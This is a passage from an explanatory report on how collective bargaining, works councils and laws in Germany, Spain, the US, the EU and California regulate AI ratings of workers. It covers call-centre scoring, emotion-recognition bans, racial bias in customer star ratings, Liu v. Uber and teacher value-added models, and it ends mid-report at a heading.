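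The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which the pro-union American think tank published on 30 November 2026, adds that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and that unions enable them to act on what they see. Irene's colleagues, for example, know that callers who dispute their bills take longer, which the vendor may not know. A union can also negotiate over matters that individual rights don't cover. European data-protection law lets Irene correct a transcript, but a union could get the weight on speed reduced in exchange for something the employer wants, such as later opening hours.

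### Works councils in Germany and Spain

In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, which represents them whether or not they belong to a union. The Works Constitution Act gives the council co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer needs its agreement to use them. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. The rule therefore covers call-scoring software. The employer also needs the council's agreement on general principles of appraisal and on performance-related pay, so the council could negotiate over Irene's weights and cut-off as well as the software.

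If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council so has no permanent veto, but it can ask a court to stop an employer from using the software before the dispute is settled. Since 2021 the act has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. The employer pays the expert, but the two sides must agree on who it is and on the fee.

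Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Nell Gieser of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) studied how German unions have used this kind of power. According to a summary in Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*, a major telecommunications union negotiated agreements that restrict managers' access to individual workers' performance data. Under a strict version, Irene's supervisor might see the team's average but not Irene's 74.3, and so would find it hard to cite that figure in a warning letter.

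Co-determination does not cover every use of AI or every worker. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court held that a works council had no say over employees' use of ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see the data the chatbot recorded. Managers who draft appraisals on their own accounts might escape the monitoring rule in the same way, though the council could still claim a say over appraisal principles. Fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council.

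Spanish law gives workers' representatives a right to information but not to a joint decision. Since 2021, companies in every sector have had to tell representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. Irene's representatives would learn that speed counts for 30% without her having to ask. Representatives can also give an opinion before the employer introduces or revises a system for monitoring work or paying bonuses, but the employer may ignore it.

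### The American duty to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires a private employer with a unionised workforce to bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment. The employer must notify the union before changing them and negotiate in good faith. It does not have to agree, and after a genuine deadlock it can usually put its final offer into effect. An American union's power to stop a rating system therefore depends on what it can offer in exchange or whether it can credibly threaten to strike.

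In Colgate-Palmolive (1997), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act, held that an employer must bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace (FindLaw, *NLRB Rules Employers Must Bargain Over Placement and Use of Hidden Surveillance*). The case for bargaining over call scoring is at least as strong, because the scores also determine pay.

Employers must also give unions the information they need to bargain or to pursue a grievance (a formal complaint under the contract). A union could ask for every agent's scores and look for the accent pattern that Irene cannot see in her own file. But in Detroit Edison v. NLRB (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a company did not have to hand its aptitude tests directly to a union, or release named employees' scores without their consent. A vendor could cite that ruling to withhold its scoring rules. Anonymous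 scores would still show the pattern if the file recorded each agent's first language.

The federal act does not cover public employees, whose bargaining rights depend on state law. Texas prohibits collective bargaining by teachers, so the Houston teachers' union challenged its district's value-added scores in court instead.

### How labour-board policy has shifted

A union can give up its right to bargain over a subject, and the NLRB has changed its standard for deciding when a contract does this. Endurance Environmental Solutions installed cameras without bargaining, relying on a contract clause that let it "implement changes in equipment". In December 2024 the board ruled against the company. CalChamber's *NLRB Decision Makes It Harder to Make Changes in Unionized Workplaces* (2024) explains that the clause did not mention monitoring, and nothing in the bargaining history suggested that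 the union had agreed to it. The board required a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, a standard it had followed for more than 70 years, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*. Foley & Lardner's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers* (2024) notes that the board overruled MV Transportation, a 2019 decision that had given employers more freedom.

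If Irene's union had the same equipment clause in its contract, her employer would have to bargain before introducing call scoring. Under the 2019 test, however, the employer could argue that software is equipment and introduce it without bargaining.

Crystal Carey, the NLRB's general counsel, wants the board to restore the 2019 test. Her *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) also announced plans to challenge two 2023 decisions on employers' duty to bargain before making changes, because she believes they slow down contracts. She told regional offices to keep applying current law in the meantime. By custom the board reverses precedent only with three votes, and James Macy's appointment on 17 August 2026 made that possible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). The enlarged Republican majority made its first reversal in September, on the separate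 issue of workers' outbursts (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). As of early December, the board does not appear to have overturned Endurance.

A separate change in 2025 concerned monitoring that discourages people from organising. Mignucci (2025), in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, explains that ordinary algorithmic monitoring does not count as an unfair labour practice because it is not "out of the ordinary". She argues that it can deter organising as much as a manager searching emails for signs of a union campaign, which is illegal. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel, had proposed a stricter rule in the NLRB's *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, under which the board would presume that an employer breaks the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organising.

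Her acting successor withdrew that memo on 14 February 2025, along with more than two dozen others. Cowen (2025), in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, blamed an unsustainable backlog of cases. The board had never adopted the proposal, so withdrawing it did not change the duty to bargain. Whether Endurance remains in force matters more for a workforce that already has a union.

### Clauses in union contracts

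Many union contracts now mention AI. The president of the NewsGuild, which represents American journalists, told Axios that 85 to 90 of its contracts explicitly cover AI (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). Many media clauses deal with published content and job losses rather than ratings, but unions in several industries have also bargained over monitoring and its use against workers.

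Advance notice is the most modest protection. A three-year contract described in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* requires ABC News to notify union members before it introduces AI into newsroom workflows, and to negotiate over the effects. AFSCME, a union of public employees, recommends a broader clause in *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), which would prevent an employer from introducing, expanding or modifying monitoring without notice and bargaining. Covering expansion and modification matters because an employer might introduce call scoring for training and attach a bonus to it a year later.

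In education, a contract between the State of Washington and a public employees' union, which runs to June 2027, requires notice and a chance to bargain over changes to working conditions, including electronic monitoring. The example is from NLRB Research's *CBA Research Memo* (2026), which a language model compiled from a database of contracts. The memo also quotes a security company's contract, due to expire in December 2028, in which the union agreed to let the company keep control over the "methods and means of monitoring, evaluating or investigating" its employees' performance. Even under *Endurance*, that wording would probably let the company introduce a rating system without bargaining.

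Delivery drivers have stronger limits on discipline. According to the Teamsters (2023), the union's 2023 contract with UPS prevents the company from issuing any discipline based solely on technology. The earlier clause covered only dismissal, so a driver could still get a warning, according to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*. But as with SB 947, a manager's opinion can be enough to satisfy the new clause, and the clause would not restore a bonus. In California, a weak clause could leave workers worse off, because SB 947 exempts some union contracts.

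Clauses on human decisions provide a more active check. AFSCME's wording would require someone to independently verify any automated inference before the employer used it for discipline. Spain's 2021 national agreement for banks gives employees the right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables, except where the law allows them, and to ask for a person to intervene. Neither clause specifies what evidence that person must examine, so a reviewer could rely on faulty transcripts, as a reviewer could under SB 947.

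Collective agreements can restrict managers' access to data and give workers access to their own. The German telecommunications agreements limit what managers can see, and Teamsters for a Democratic Union explains that the distraction sensors in UPS cabs record no data and give none to management. American contracts less often give workers access to their own data, although a union would struggle to contest a score without it.

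Joint committees give a union a regular place to raise such problems, though a right to discuss a system is weaker than a right to stop it. Engineers and other technology staff at the New York Times struck for eight days in 2024 and won a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence" (the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*). At the publisher Ziff Davis, an AI subcommittee receives advance notice of planned uses and evaluates them (CWA's *Case Study Ziff Davis AI Bargaining* (2026)).

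The clearest bans are on methods of collecting data. In December 2024 a group of Google Help staff employed by the contractor Accenture ratified a contract under which Accenture "shall not use keystroke or mouse monitoring programs to track or assess" them. The Alphabet Workers Union's summary confirms the ban. It covers assessment as well as discipline, so it would also prevent Accenture from using this monitoring to decide a bonus. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) reports that the contract also creates a committee at which management must consider workers' views on software tools. At UPS, the 2023 contract provides that "Vehicles may not be equipped with inward-facing cameras", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a critic of both the company and the union. If a device includes such a camera, UPS must disable it.

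Performance reviews are still a newer subject of bargaining. In their 2026 negotiations, New York Times journalists wanted protections against the use of AI in these reviews, as Axios reported in *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026).

### A survey of union members

In a study for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation concerned with inequality, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez tried to find out how many workers have such clauses in their contracts. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,634 American union members for him in January and February 2025. The members picked the protections they believed their contract contained from a list of six, which included notice of monitoring and a right to dispute decisions. He published the results in March 2026 as *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management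 and surveillance*.

Of the members surveyed, 38% reported at least one protection and 42% did not know whether they had any. Notice was the most common, at 23%, followed by an explanation of how the employer would use the data, at 18%. Only 12% reported a right to correct data. About 20% said their contract contained no protections, and roughly two-thirds of those who gave a definite answer reported at least one. Hertel-Fernandez therefore overstates his result when he concludes that a majority of members report lacking such provisions.

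About half of the members (49%) agreed that they understood how electronic tracking affected their job. Fewer (38%) felt that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology, and 34% disagreed. According to the Equitable Growth appendix, each additional protection that members reported was associated with a rise of 0.15 points in understanding and 0.21 points in input on five-point scales, after adjusting for demographics, sector and union. Three additional protections would therefore correspond to about 0.6 points more input, which is a noticeable difference but far from giving members control over the technology.

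The survey cannot show that the contracts produced these feelings, because members who attend meetings may both know their contract better and feel more influential. Hertel-Fernandez says that his results are not causal. He also did not check members' answers against their contracts. Some answers may be wrong, since 51% of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a protection, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025, even though unions have paid more attention to AI in recent years. Nor did the survey measure whether any clause corrected a rating, prevented a dismissal or made scores more accurate. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the protections work, though it is good evidence that many members do not know what protection they have.

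### Workers without a union

Nearly 90% of American workers, about 130 million people by Axios's count, have no union representation. Coverage also depends on how strong unions are rather than on how much workers are monitored. Equitable Growth compared nine industries and found that the ones where workers reported the most monitoring were not generally the ones where union members reported the most protections. Retail workers, for example, reported a lot of monitoring and few protections.

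Supporters reply that low coverage is a reason to make organising easier. The Economic Policy Institute cites survey data in which 43% of nonunion workers, or about 56 million people, would vote for a union. It supports the PRO Act, a federal bill to strengthen organising and bargaining. Federal law also protects private-sector employees from retaliation when they act together without a union, so Irene and her colleagues could jointly complain about the transcripts. However, the law does not oblige their employer to negotiate.

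Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, told Axios that lawmakers could turn union-negotiated rules into federal policy. That would extend the benefits of bargaining to workers who have never had a union contract. Hertel-Fernandez also favours legislation alongside bargaining, and his numbers support that combination better than a policy that relies on unions alone.

Even a successful union can end up small. In June 2023, 118 Google Help workers voted overwhelmingly to unionise, and Google soon laid off all but 40. Only 26 remained in the group when it won the ban on keystroke monitoring. Outsourcing also makes bargaining harder, because the company that employs the staff may not choose the tools that rate them. In 2026 the NLRB found that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain alongside Accenture, a decision the union welcomed in NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's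 Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. If a call centre scores its agents as a client demands, the client may need to join the bargaining too.

### Late notice and technical knowledge

Bargaining also works badly once the employer has signed a three-year licence and trained its supervisors. Late consultation has been a problem in UK call centres. David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, told Finunions that workers cannot genuinely negotiate unless they have information before a system arrives. European unions want binding rules on algorithmic management in the Quality Jobs Act, an EU initiative planned for December 2026.

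A committee does not guarantee that information. In May 2026 the union for the New York Times's technology staff accused the company of using AI to monitor their performance in breach of their contract and without notifying the union (Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*). The union filed two grievances and a charge of unfair labour practice. The journalists' union filed a separate charge because, it says, the company refused repeated requests for information about AI (NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action*). These are allegations rather than findings, but a union without a contract would have had fewer ways to pursue them.

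A union that gets the documents may not understand them. Few shop stewards can tell whether a 2% transcription error rate hides a much higher rate for one accent. Germany's rule on experts addresses this problem, and the cost is modest for a large workforce. An expert who charged €20,000 would cost an employer with 400 agents €50 per agent. American unions usually have to pay for experts themselves, although national unions can share expertise between workplaces. AFSCME, for example, offers its negotiators workshops, model clauses and a template for requesting information about new technology.

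### Members with opposite interests

A rating system rewards some of a union's members at the expense of others. Suppose Irene's colleague Marek scores 70 for quality, 92 for speed and 64 from customers. His total is 75.4, just enough for a bonus. The union proposes to raise the weight on quality from 50% to 70% and cut the weight on speed from 30% to 10%:

Irene: 0.7 × 82 + 0.1 × 61 + 0.2 × 75 = 78.5

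Marek: 0.7 × 70 + 0.1 × 92 + 0.2 × 64 = 71.0

Irene gains a bonus and Marek loses his. If most agents are fast like Marek, a union that follows its majority may defend the measure that hurts Irene. Workers with an unusual accent or a disability are especially likely to be outvoted.

American unions have a legal duty to represent every worker in the group fairly, but courts let them make reasonable compromises between members. A union also cannot sign away its members' protection against discrimination, so Irene could still bring her own claim. The conflict is smaller when the union is correcting an error rather than choosing a weight. With a fixed cut-off, giving Irene credit for the identity checks the system missed does not hurt Marek. If the employer instead gives bonuses to the top 20% of agents, every point Irene recovers could push someone else out of that 20%, and the union would have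 a reason to bargain over the ranking itself.

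## The view that some ratings should be banned: emotion scores and customer stars

A union can bargain to move weight from speed to quality in Irene's score. Some opponents of AI ratings think certain measures should not be open to bargaining, because no weighting, notice or appeal can make them valid or fair. They also worry that a bad measure, such as a software rating of Irene's empathy, can seem sound because her employer announces it, explains the result and names someone who hears appeals.

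The argument for a ban is strongest when a worker has no way to prove a rating wrong. Irene can play a recording to show that she checked a caller's identity, but if the software marks her as irritated, no recording can show what she felt. A supervisor who reviews the score can only substitute a guess of their own for the software's. With customer stars, her employer cannot make customers rate only her work, because it has no authority over them.

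Lawmakers have accepted the argument for emotion scores much more readily than for stars.

### Whether software can detect feelings

Emotion software measures outward signs, such as eyebrow position or vocal pitch, and matches them to labels such as "angry". This works only if people who feel the same thing show the same signs. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on the face and six common emotions. They found that expressions vary substantially between cultures and situations, and that one facial movement can accompany several emotions. Barrett estimated that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating.

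Call centre products that score emotion mostly analyse the voice. Researchers usually test such software by asking listeners to label recorded clips and checking whether the software's labels match. In a 2024 competition on natural speech at the Odyssey speech workshop, the winning system matched the listeners' label on fewer than 40% of clips, with eight labels to choose from. Newer models probably do better. But even a perfect match would show only that the software can reproduce the judgements of listeners, who do not know what the speaker felt.

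Errors can also fall more heavily on some groups. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition services. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Those products are old, and Microsoft, which made one of them, announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature.

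Rare emotions create a further problem. Suppose software flags 80% of the calls in which an agent is angry and wrongly flags 5% of the calls in which she is calm. Irene takes 800 calls a month and is angry in eight of them:

Correct flags: 0.80 × 8 = 6.4

False flags: 0.05 × 792 = 39.6

Her supervisor would see about 46 flagged calls, and roughly six in seven of the flags would be wrong.

### The EU ban on inferring workers' emotions

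Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits vendors from selling, and employers from using, AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, so the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and the imbalance of power at work.

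Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Like the draft on high-risk systems, these guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

The article does not restrict the kind of data a system uses, but the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data because the act defines emotion recognition systems that way elsewhere. Biometric data is data that technical processing extracts from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. It includes voice, facial expression, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. One of the Commission's examples of a prohibited practice is a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger.

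Software that detects irritation in the pitch of Irene's voice is therefore illegal, but a program that marks her as irritated because her transcript contains "as I've already told you" is probably legal. Her lawyer could argue that the ban still applies because the transcript comes from her voice, and the Commission's example of permitted analysis concerns the tone of an article, not a transcribed call. Even if it is legal, the text-based program would count as a high-risk system. The distinction is hard to defend scientifically because neither method establishes what she felt. One practical advantage of text is that Irene can see which sentence lowered her score.

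Employers may still record visible behaviour. The Commission would let a broadcaster count how often its newsreaders smile, but not infer from the smiles that the newsreaders are happy. A vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". An empathy score that software derives from tone of voice would probably be illegal, while a score for whether an employee apologises after a caller reports a fault would probably be lawful.

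The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means therapy with certified medical devices, so a tool that monitors staff for burnout remains illegal. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if stress creates a specific danger, but may not use the results to assess that person's work. The ban does not cover systems that detect a driver's fatigue, because the act treats fatigue as a physical state.

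Two of the Commission's call centre examples give employers more freedom. A call centre may use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect her assessment or promotion. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) points out that this exemption appears nowhere in the act or its preamble, so an employer that relies on it takes a legal risk. A call centre may also track its customers' emotions, for instance to help agents cope with angry callers. Irene's employer could then try to rate her by how angry her callers sound when they hang up, which the guidelines do not clearly rule out. Her score would depend on doubtful emotion detection and on how callers feel about their bills.

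### California's rule on emotional states

Governor Newsom signed AB 1883 on the same day as SB 947. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI-based surveillance tool on employees for "Recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state." A surveillance tool is anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour other than by a person's direct observation. The act also prohibits employers from using such tools to collect neural data, which come from measuring the nervous system. It sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

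*California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes the ban as covering predictions from biometric data, but the statute isn't limited to biometric data. A program that infers Irene's irritation from her transcripts would probably be unlawful in California, though the EU probably allows it.

The Californian rule is weaker in other respects. It protects only employees, while the Commission applies the EU ban to self-employed workers too. The Californian rule allows surveillance "to ensure safety" without defining safety or requiring the employer to show that the tool is necessary, so an employer could try to justify general stress monitoring on that ground. It also exempts some aircraft and defence work. The maximum civil penalty is $500 per violation, as under SB 947.

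The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier drafts let employees sue and restricted much more, including facial recognition and inferences about disability or religion. The signed act leaves enforcement to the same officials as SB 947, but one clause still mentions an employee who recovers the penalty, so Irene could not be sure whether she may bring a case herself.

### Racial bias on a home-services platform

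The best recent evidence on customer ratings comes from Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles, who published *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* in Nature in 2025. They studied records from a platform where customers in the United States and Canada hire people to work in their homes. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that the data covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. The platform switched from a scale of one to five stars to a thumbs up or thumbs down without warning customers, which allowed the researchers to compare ratings before and after the change.

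Under the five-star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Customers could produce a gap of that size by giving non-white workers four stars instead of five on seven more jobs in every hundred. Non-white workers' ratings were only about 1.5% lower, but they earned 9% less, a difference of $3,600 for someone who would otherwise earn $40,000. Much of this harm came from the formula the platform used to calculate pay from ratings.

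After the switch, both groups received the top rating about 95% of the time, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*. The income gap also closed. The clearest comparison is among workers who joined after the switch, because they had no old star ratings on their record. The Rotman School of Management reports no racial difference in these workers' earnings for the same job.

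The platform's records alone cannot rule out real differences in the quality of the work, so the researchers ran experiments in which online participants rated equivalent work by workers of different races. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers low ratings more often on the five-star scale than on the two-point scale. Bias also fell when the researchers kept the five-star scale but told participants to think only about whether the work was good or bad. DeCelles calls this the most interesting result in the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*. This is likely because a prejudiced customer can take off one star and still feel generous, but giving a thumbs down means calling good work bad.

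The researchers studied only male workers, and in Springer Nature Communities' *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* they call for replication. Results from one platform may not apply to taxis or hospitals. A new scale also cannot fix ratings from customers who are unable to judge the work. In *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*, Kathryn Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined more than 8,000 online medical consultations for these infections. Patients gave five stars to about 91% of the consultations that ended with an antibiotic and to about 73% of those that ended with no prescription. Viruses cause most respiratory tract infections, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. A doctor who correctly refuses to prescribe an antibiotic risks a lower rating on either scale.

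### Liu v. Uber

Thomas Liu, an Asian-American man from Hawaii, drove for Uber in San Diego until the company deactivated his account because his average rating had fallen below 4.6. A driver with 89 five-star ratings and 11 one-star ratings averages 4.56, so a small share of hostile passengers can put a driver below the cut-off. Liu sued in 2020, arguing that the cut-off has a disparate impact because passengers rate non-white drivers lower. The EEOC (2023) supported his appeal.

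Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the first complaint in March 2021 as "sparse and poorly drafted", but let Liu amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Wins Dismissal of Star-Rating Racial Bias Claims, For Now* (2021), he added that it was not difficult to imagine a successful claim against such a policy. Liu's lawyers then surveyed drivers, but in *Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the survey used "the wrong denominator" because it compared drivers who had lost their accounts rather than all drivers.

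To illustrate the court's point, suppose Uber has 100 white and 100 Black drivers and deactivates five in each group for low ratings. It also deactivates 15 white drivers and five Black drivers for other reasons. Low ratings then account for 25% of deactivations among white drivers and 50% among Black drivers, although the risk of losing an account over ratings is 5% for both groups.

The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in June 2024. Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Uber Driver's Race Bias Class Suit* (2024) quotes its finding that the survey offered no "plausible basis" for inferring an unequal effect on minorities. Liu's lawyers had replied that only Uber held the statistics and that they could not get them before discovery. The EEOC asked the full court to rehear the case in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). Bloomberg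 Law reported that the agency argued the judges had demanded too much proof too early. The agency would be unlikely to file such a brief under its current policy on disparate impact.

Liu lost because he lacked data, not because a court found Uber's ratings fair. Botelho and his colleagues could measure the bias on the platform they studied only because they had its records.

### The limit that SB 947 lost

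California nearly restricted employers' use of customer ratings by law. According to the Senate privacy committee's analysis, the March 2026 version of SB 947 would have barred employers from using these ratings as "the only or primary input data" for employment-related decisions, including pay, schedules, promotion and performance evaluation. The rule was still in the bill at the time of a later legislative analysis, but it is not in the signed act.

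The lost rule would not have helped Irene, because her customers' stars make up only 20% of her score. It would have mattered more to a plumber whose employer hands out shifts by average stars. The signed act requires corroboration only for discipline and dismissal, so the plumber's employer can keep assigning shifts this way. Even for a dismissal, the corroboration might not be independent, because the later analysis listed online customer reviews among the evidence a reviewer could use, and those could come from the same customers who gave the stars.

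### Arguments for keeping these ratings

The case for banning emotion scores that affect a worker's job is strong, because the tests of emotion detection do not support using it for pay or discipline. A supervisor can coach Irene from the words and interruptions in a recording without any claim about her feelings. Defenders of emotion tools say they can help an agent practise a calmer tone. That may be true, and private practice does little harm if nobody else sees the results, but if the software misreads voices, the agent learns only how to get a better score.

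A complete ban on customer ratings would go too far. Customers see things that managers miss, such as a driver who texts at the wheel or a plumber who never turns up. An employer that ignored these reports could put people in danger. But such reports don't make small differences between average ratings meaningful, and a complaint that a person investigates is better evidence than a fall in an average from 4.62 to 4.58.

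The Nature study supports the argument that better scales can reduce bias, at least on one platform. Under the old system, 85% of customers gave five stars, so the platform lost little detail by switching. The researchers suggest separate yes-or-no questions where an employer needs more detail, and Irene would also learn more from answers to a question such as "Did the agent answer your question?" than from three stars. This evidence favours redesigning the scale and barring employers from basing pay or dismissal mainly on customer ratings, rather than stopping them from asking customers anything at all. Such a rule would protect groups that customers mark down, but it would not necessarily raise any one person's score. If Irene's employer dropped the stars and kept the ratio between quality and speed, her total would fall from 74.3 to 74.1, because her customer rating is higher than her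 average on the software's other measures.

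## Whether a score measures the worker's own performance: the case of teachers

The five views on how law should treat AI ratings depend partly on disputed facts. Opponents of emotion scores and star ratings doubt that they are valid. Supporters of individual rights assume that a worker who sees her score can contest it, and that a human reviewer will correct a mistake. Regulation before use works only if audits find the faults that matter. Employers often argue that managers' own ratings are worse. If so, a strict rule could leave workers with a less accurate judgement.

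The best evidence on validity comes from teaching. Tennessee began using a value-added model in the 1990s, and economists have since tested such models on millions of pupils' results. The models are older and simpler than the software that scores Irene's calls, but like most ratings, they have to separate a worker's performance from the conditions she works in.

### How a value-added model works

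A teacher whose pupils do well in a test may simply have had strong pupils to begin with. A value-added model tries to remove that advantage. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, describe a pupil's score with an equation that looks like this in simplified form:

A = βX + μ + θ + ε

- A is the pupil's score at the end of the year, on a scale where the average is 0 and about two-thirds of pupils fall between −1 and 1 (one unit is one standard deviation).
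- X is what the school already knows about the pupil and the class, above all last year's test scores, and β is how strongly each of these facts predicts the new score.
- μ is the teacher's effect, or value added, which is 0 for an average teacher.
- θ is anything else that affected the whole class, such as building work outside the window on the day of the test.
- ε is everything else about the individual pupil, such as an illness or a lucky guess.

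Suppose Dana teaches maths to 24 ten-year-olds. The model predicts that one of them will score 0.35, but he scores 0.15, a difference of −0.20. Dana's raw estimate is the average of these differences across her class. If it is −0.20, her pupils did worse on average than similar pupils elsewhere, but the figure combines her own effect with the class's luck and the pupils' luck, and nobody can observe the three separately.

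Luck matters more in a small class. If one pupil is ill and scores 1.2 below his prediction, he lowers the average of a class of 24 by 0.05 and the average of a class of 12 by 0.10. Statisticians therefore multiply the raw estimate by a number between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards the average. They call this shrinkage. If a teacher's true effect stays the same from year to year, the multiplier is:

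V(μ) ÷ [V(μ) + (V(θ) + V(ε) ÷ n) ÷ T]

Here V is the variance of each part, meaning how widely it varies, n is the number of pupils in a class and T is the number of years of data. With plausible variances of 0.0225 for teachers, 0.0144 for classes and 0.36 for pupils, Dana's −0.20 would become:

One class of 24: 0.43 × −0.20 = −0.09

One class of 12: 0.34 × −0.20 = −0.07

Three classes of 24: 0.70 × −0.20 = −0.14

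Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate overall, because extreme results are often partly luck. It also makes an outstanding teacher with one small class look closer to average than she is.

### Houston's five bands

Houston's school district rated teachers from 2011 to 2015 with EVAAS, a value-added system sold by the software company SAS. The result made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% in the last year. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling on whether teachers could challenge these secret calculations, describes how the district turned an estimate into a label. It divided the EVAAS score by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance produces. The answer was the "Teacher Gain Index", and it put each teacher in one of five bands:

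| Teacher Gain Index | Label |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

Imagine two teachers whose estimates both have a standard error of 2.00 points:

First teacher: −3.98 ÷ 2.00 = −1.99, "below"

Second teacher: −4.02 ÷ 2.00 = −2.01, "well below"

The two teachers' estimates differ by 0.04 points, a fiftieth of the standard error, so the data give no reason to think that one teaches better than the other. But the school board used −2 as the cutoff for an ineffective teacher and monitored how many of these teachers left.

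The index can also put teachers in the wrong order, because it measures how confident the district can be that a teacher differs from the average, not how large the difference is. A teacher with an estimate of −4.5 and a standard error of 2.5 gets an index of −1.8, while one with an estimate of −2.1 and a standard error of 1.0 gets −2.1. The second teacher has the worse label, although her pupils fell short by less than half as much.

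Chance alone will put some average teachers in the low bands. If 3,000 teachers were all exactly average and the standard errors were correct, about 476 of them would score below −1, and 68 of those would be rated "well below".

### Whether the models mistake good pupils for good teaching

More data reduces random error, but it does not remove the bias that arises when a principal gives the same teacher the most difficult pupils every year. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein published a test for this problem. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what her pupils learned in fourth grade. Yet when Rothstein ran the models on data from North Carolina, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on their pupils' fourth-grade progress. Schools were evidently sorting pupils in ways that the models did not fully capture.

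Chetty and his co-authors studied how much this sorting distorts the results, using 18 million test scores from a large American school district between 1989 and 2009. They linked most of the pupils to their parents' tax records and used changes of staff as a natural experiment. If a school has three fourth-grade classes and replaces one teacher with another whose value added is 0.3 higher, average scores in that grade should rise by 0.1. If they rise by less, the model's estimate of the difference between the teachers was too large.

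Scores changed by 2.6% less than the model predicted, a shortfall the economists call forecast bias, and the data were consistent with a bias of anything up to 9.1%. The most important adjustment was for students' test scores from the previous year, since models without it had a forecast bias of more than 40%. Chetty and colleagues also found the sorting that Rothstein had described, but it had little effect on their forecasts.

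Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and replied in 2017. He got similar results but found that when better-rated teachers arrived in a grade, the incoming pupils also tended to have higher earlier scores. After adjusting for this, he estimated a moderate bias. Chetty and his co-authors answered that the pattern arises partly because the same earlier scores are used to estimate the teachers' ratings. The two sides still disagree about the size of the bias, but neither thinks value-added scores are meaningless. As an expert for the Houston teachers, Rothstein agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results.

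In a companion paper, Chetty and his co-authors followed pupils into adulthood. They found that one year with a teacher whose value added was one standard deviation above average raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. This matters because a teacher could raise test scores by drilling pupils in exam technique, which would not obviously help them earn more. Rothstein found the long-term results too sensitive to the choice of adjustments to support strong conclusions.

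### The random-assignment experiment

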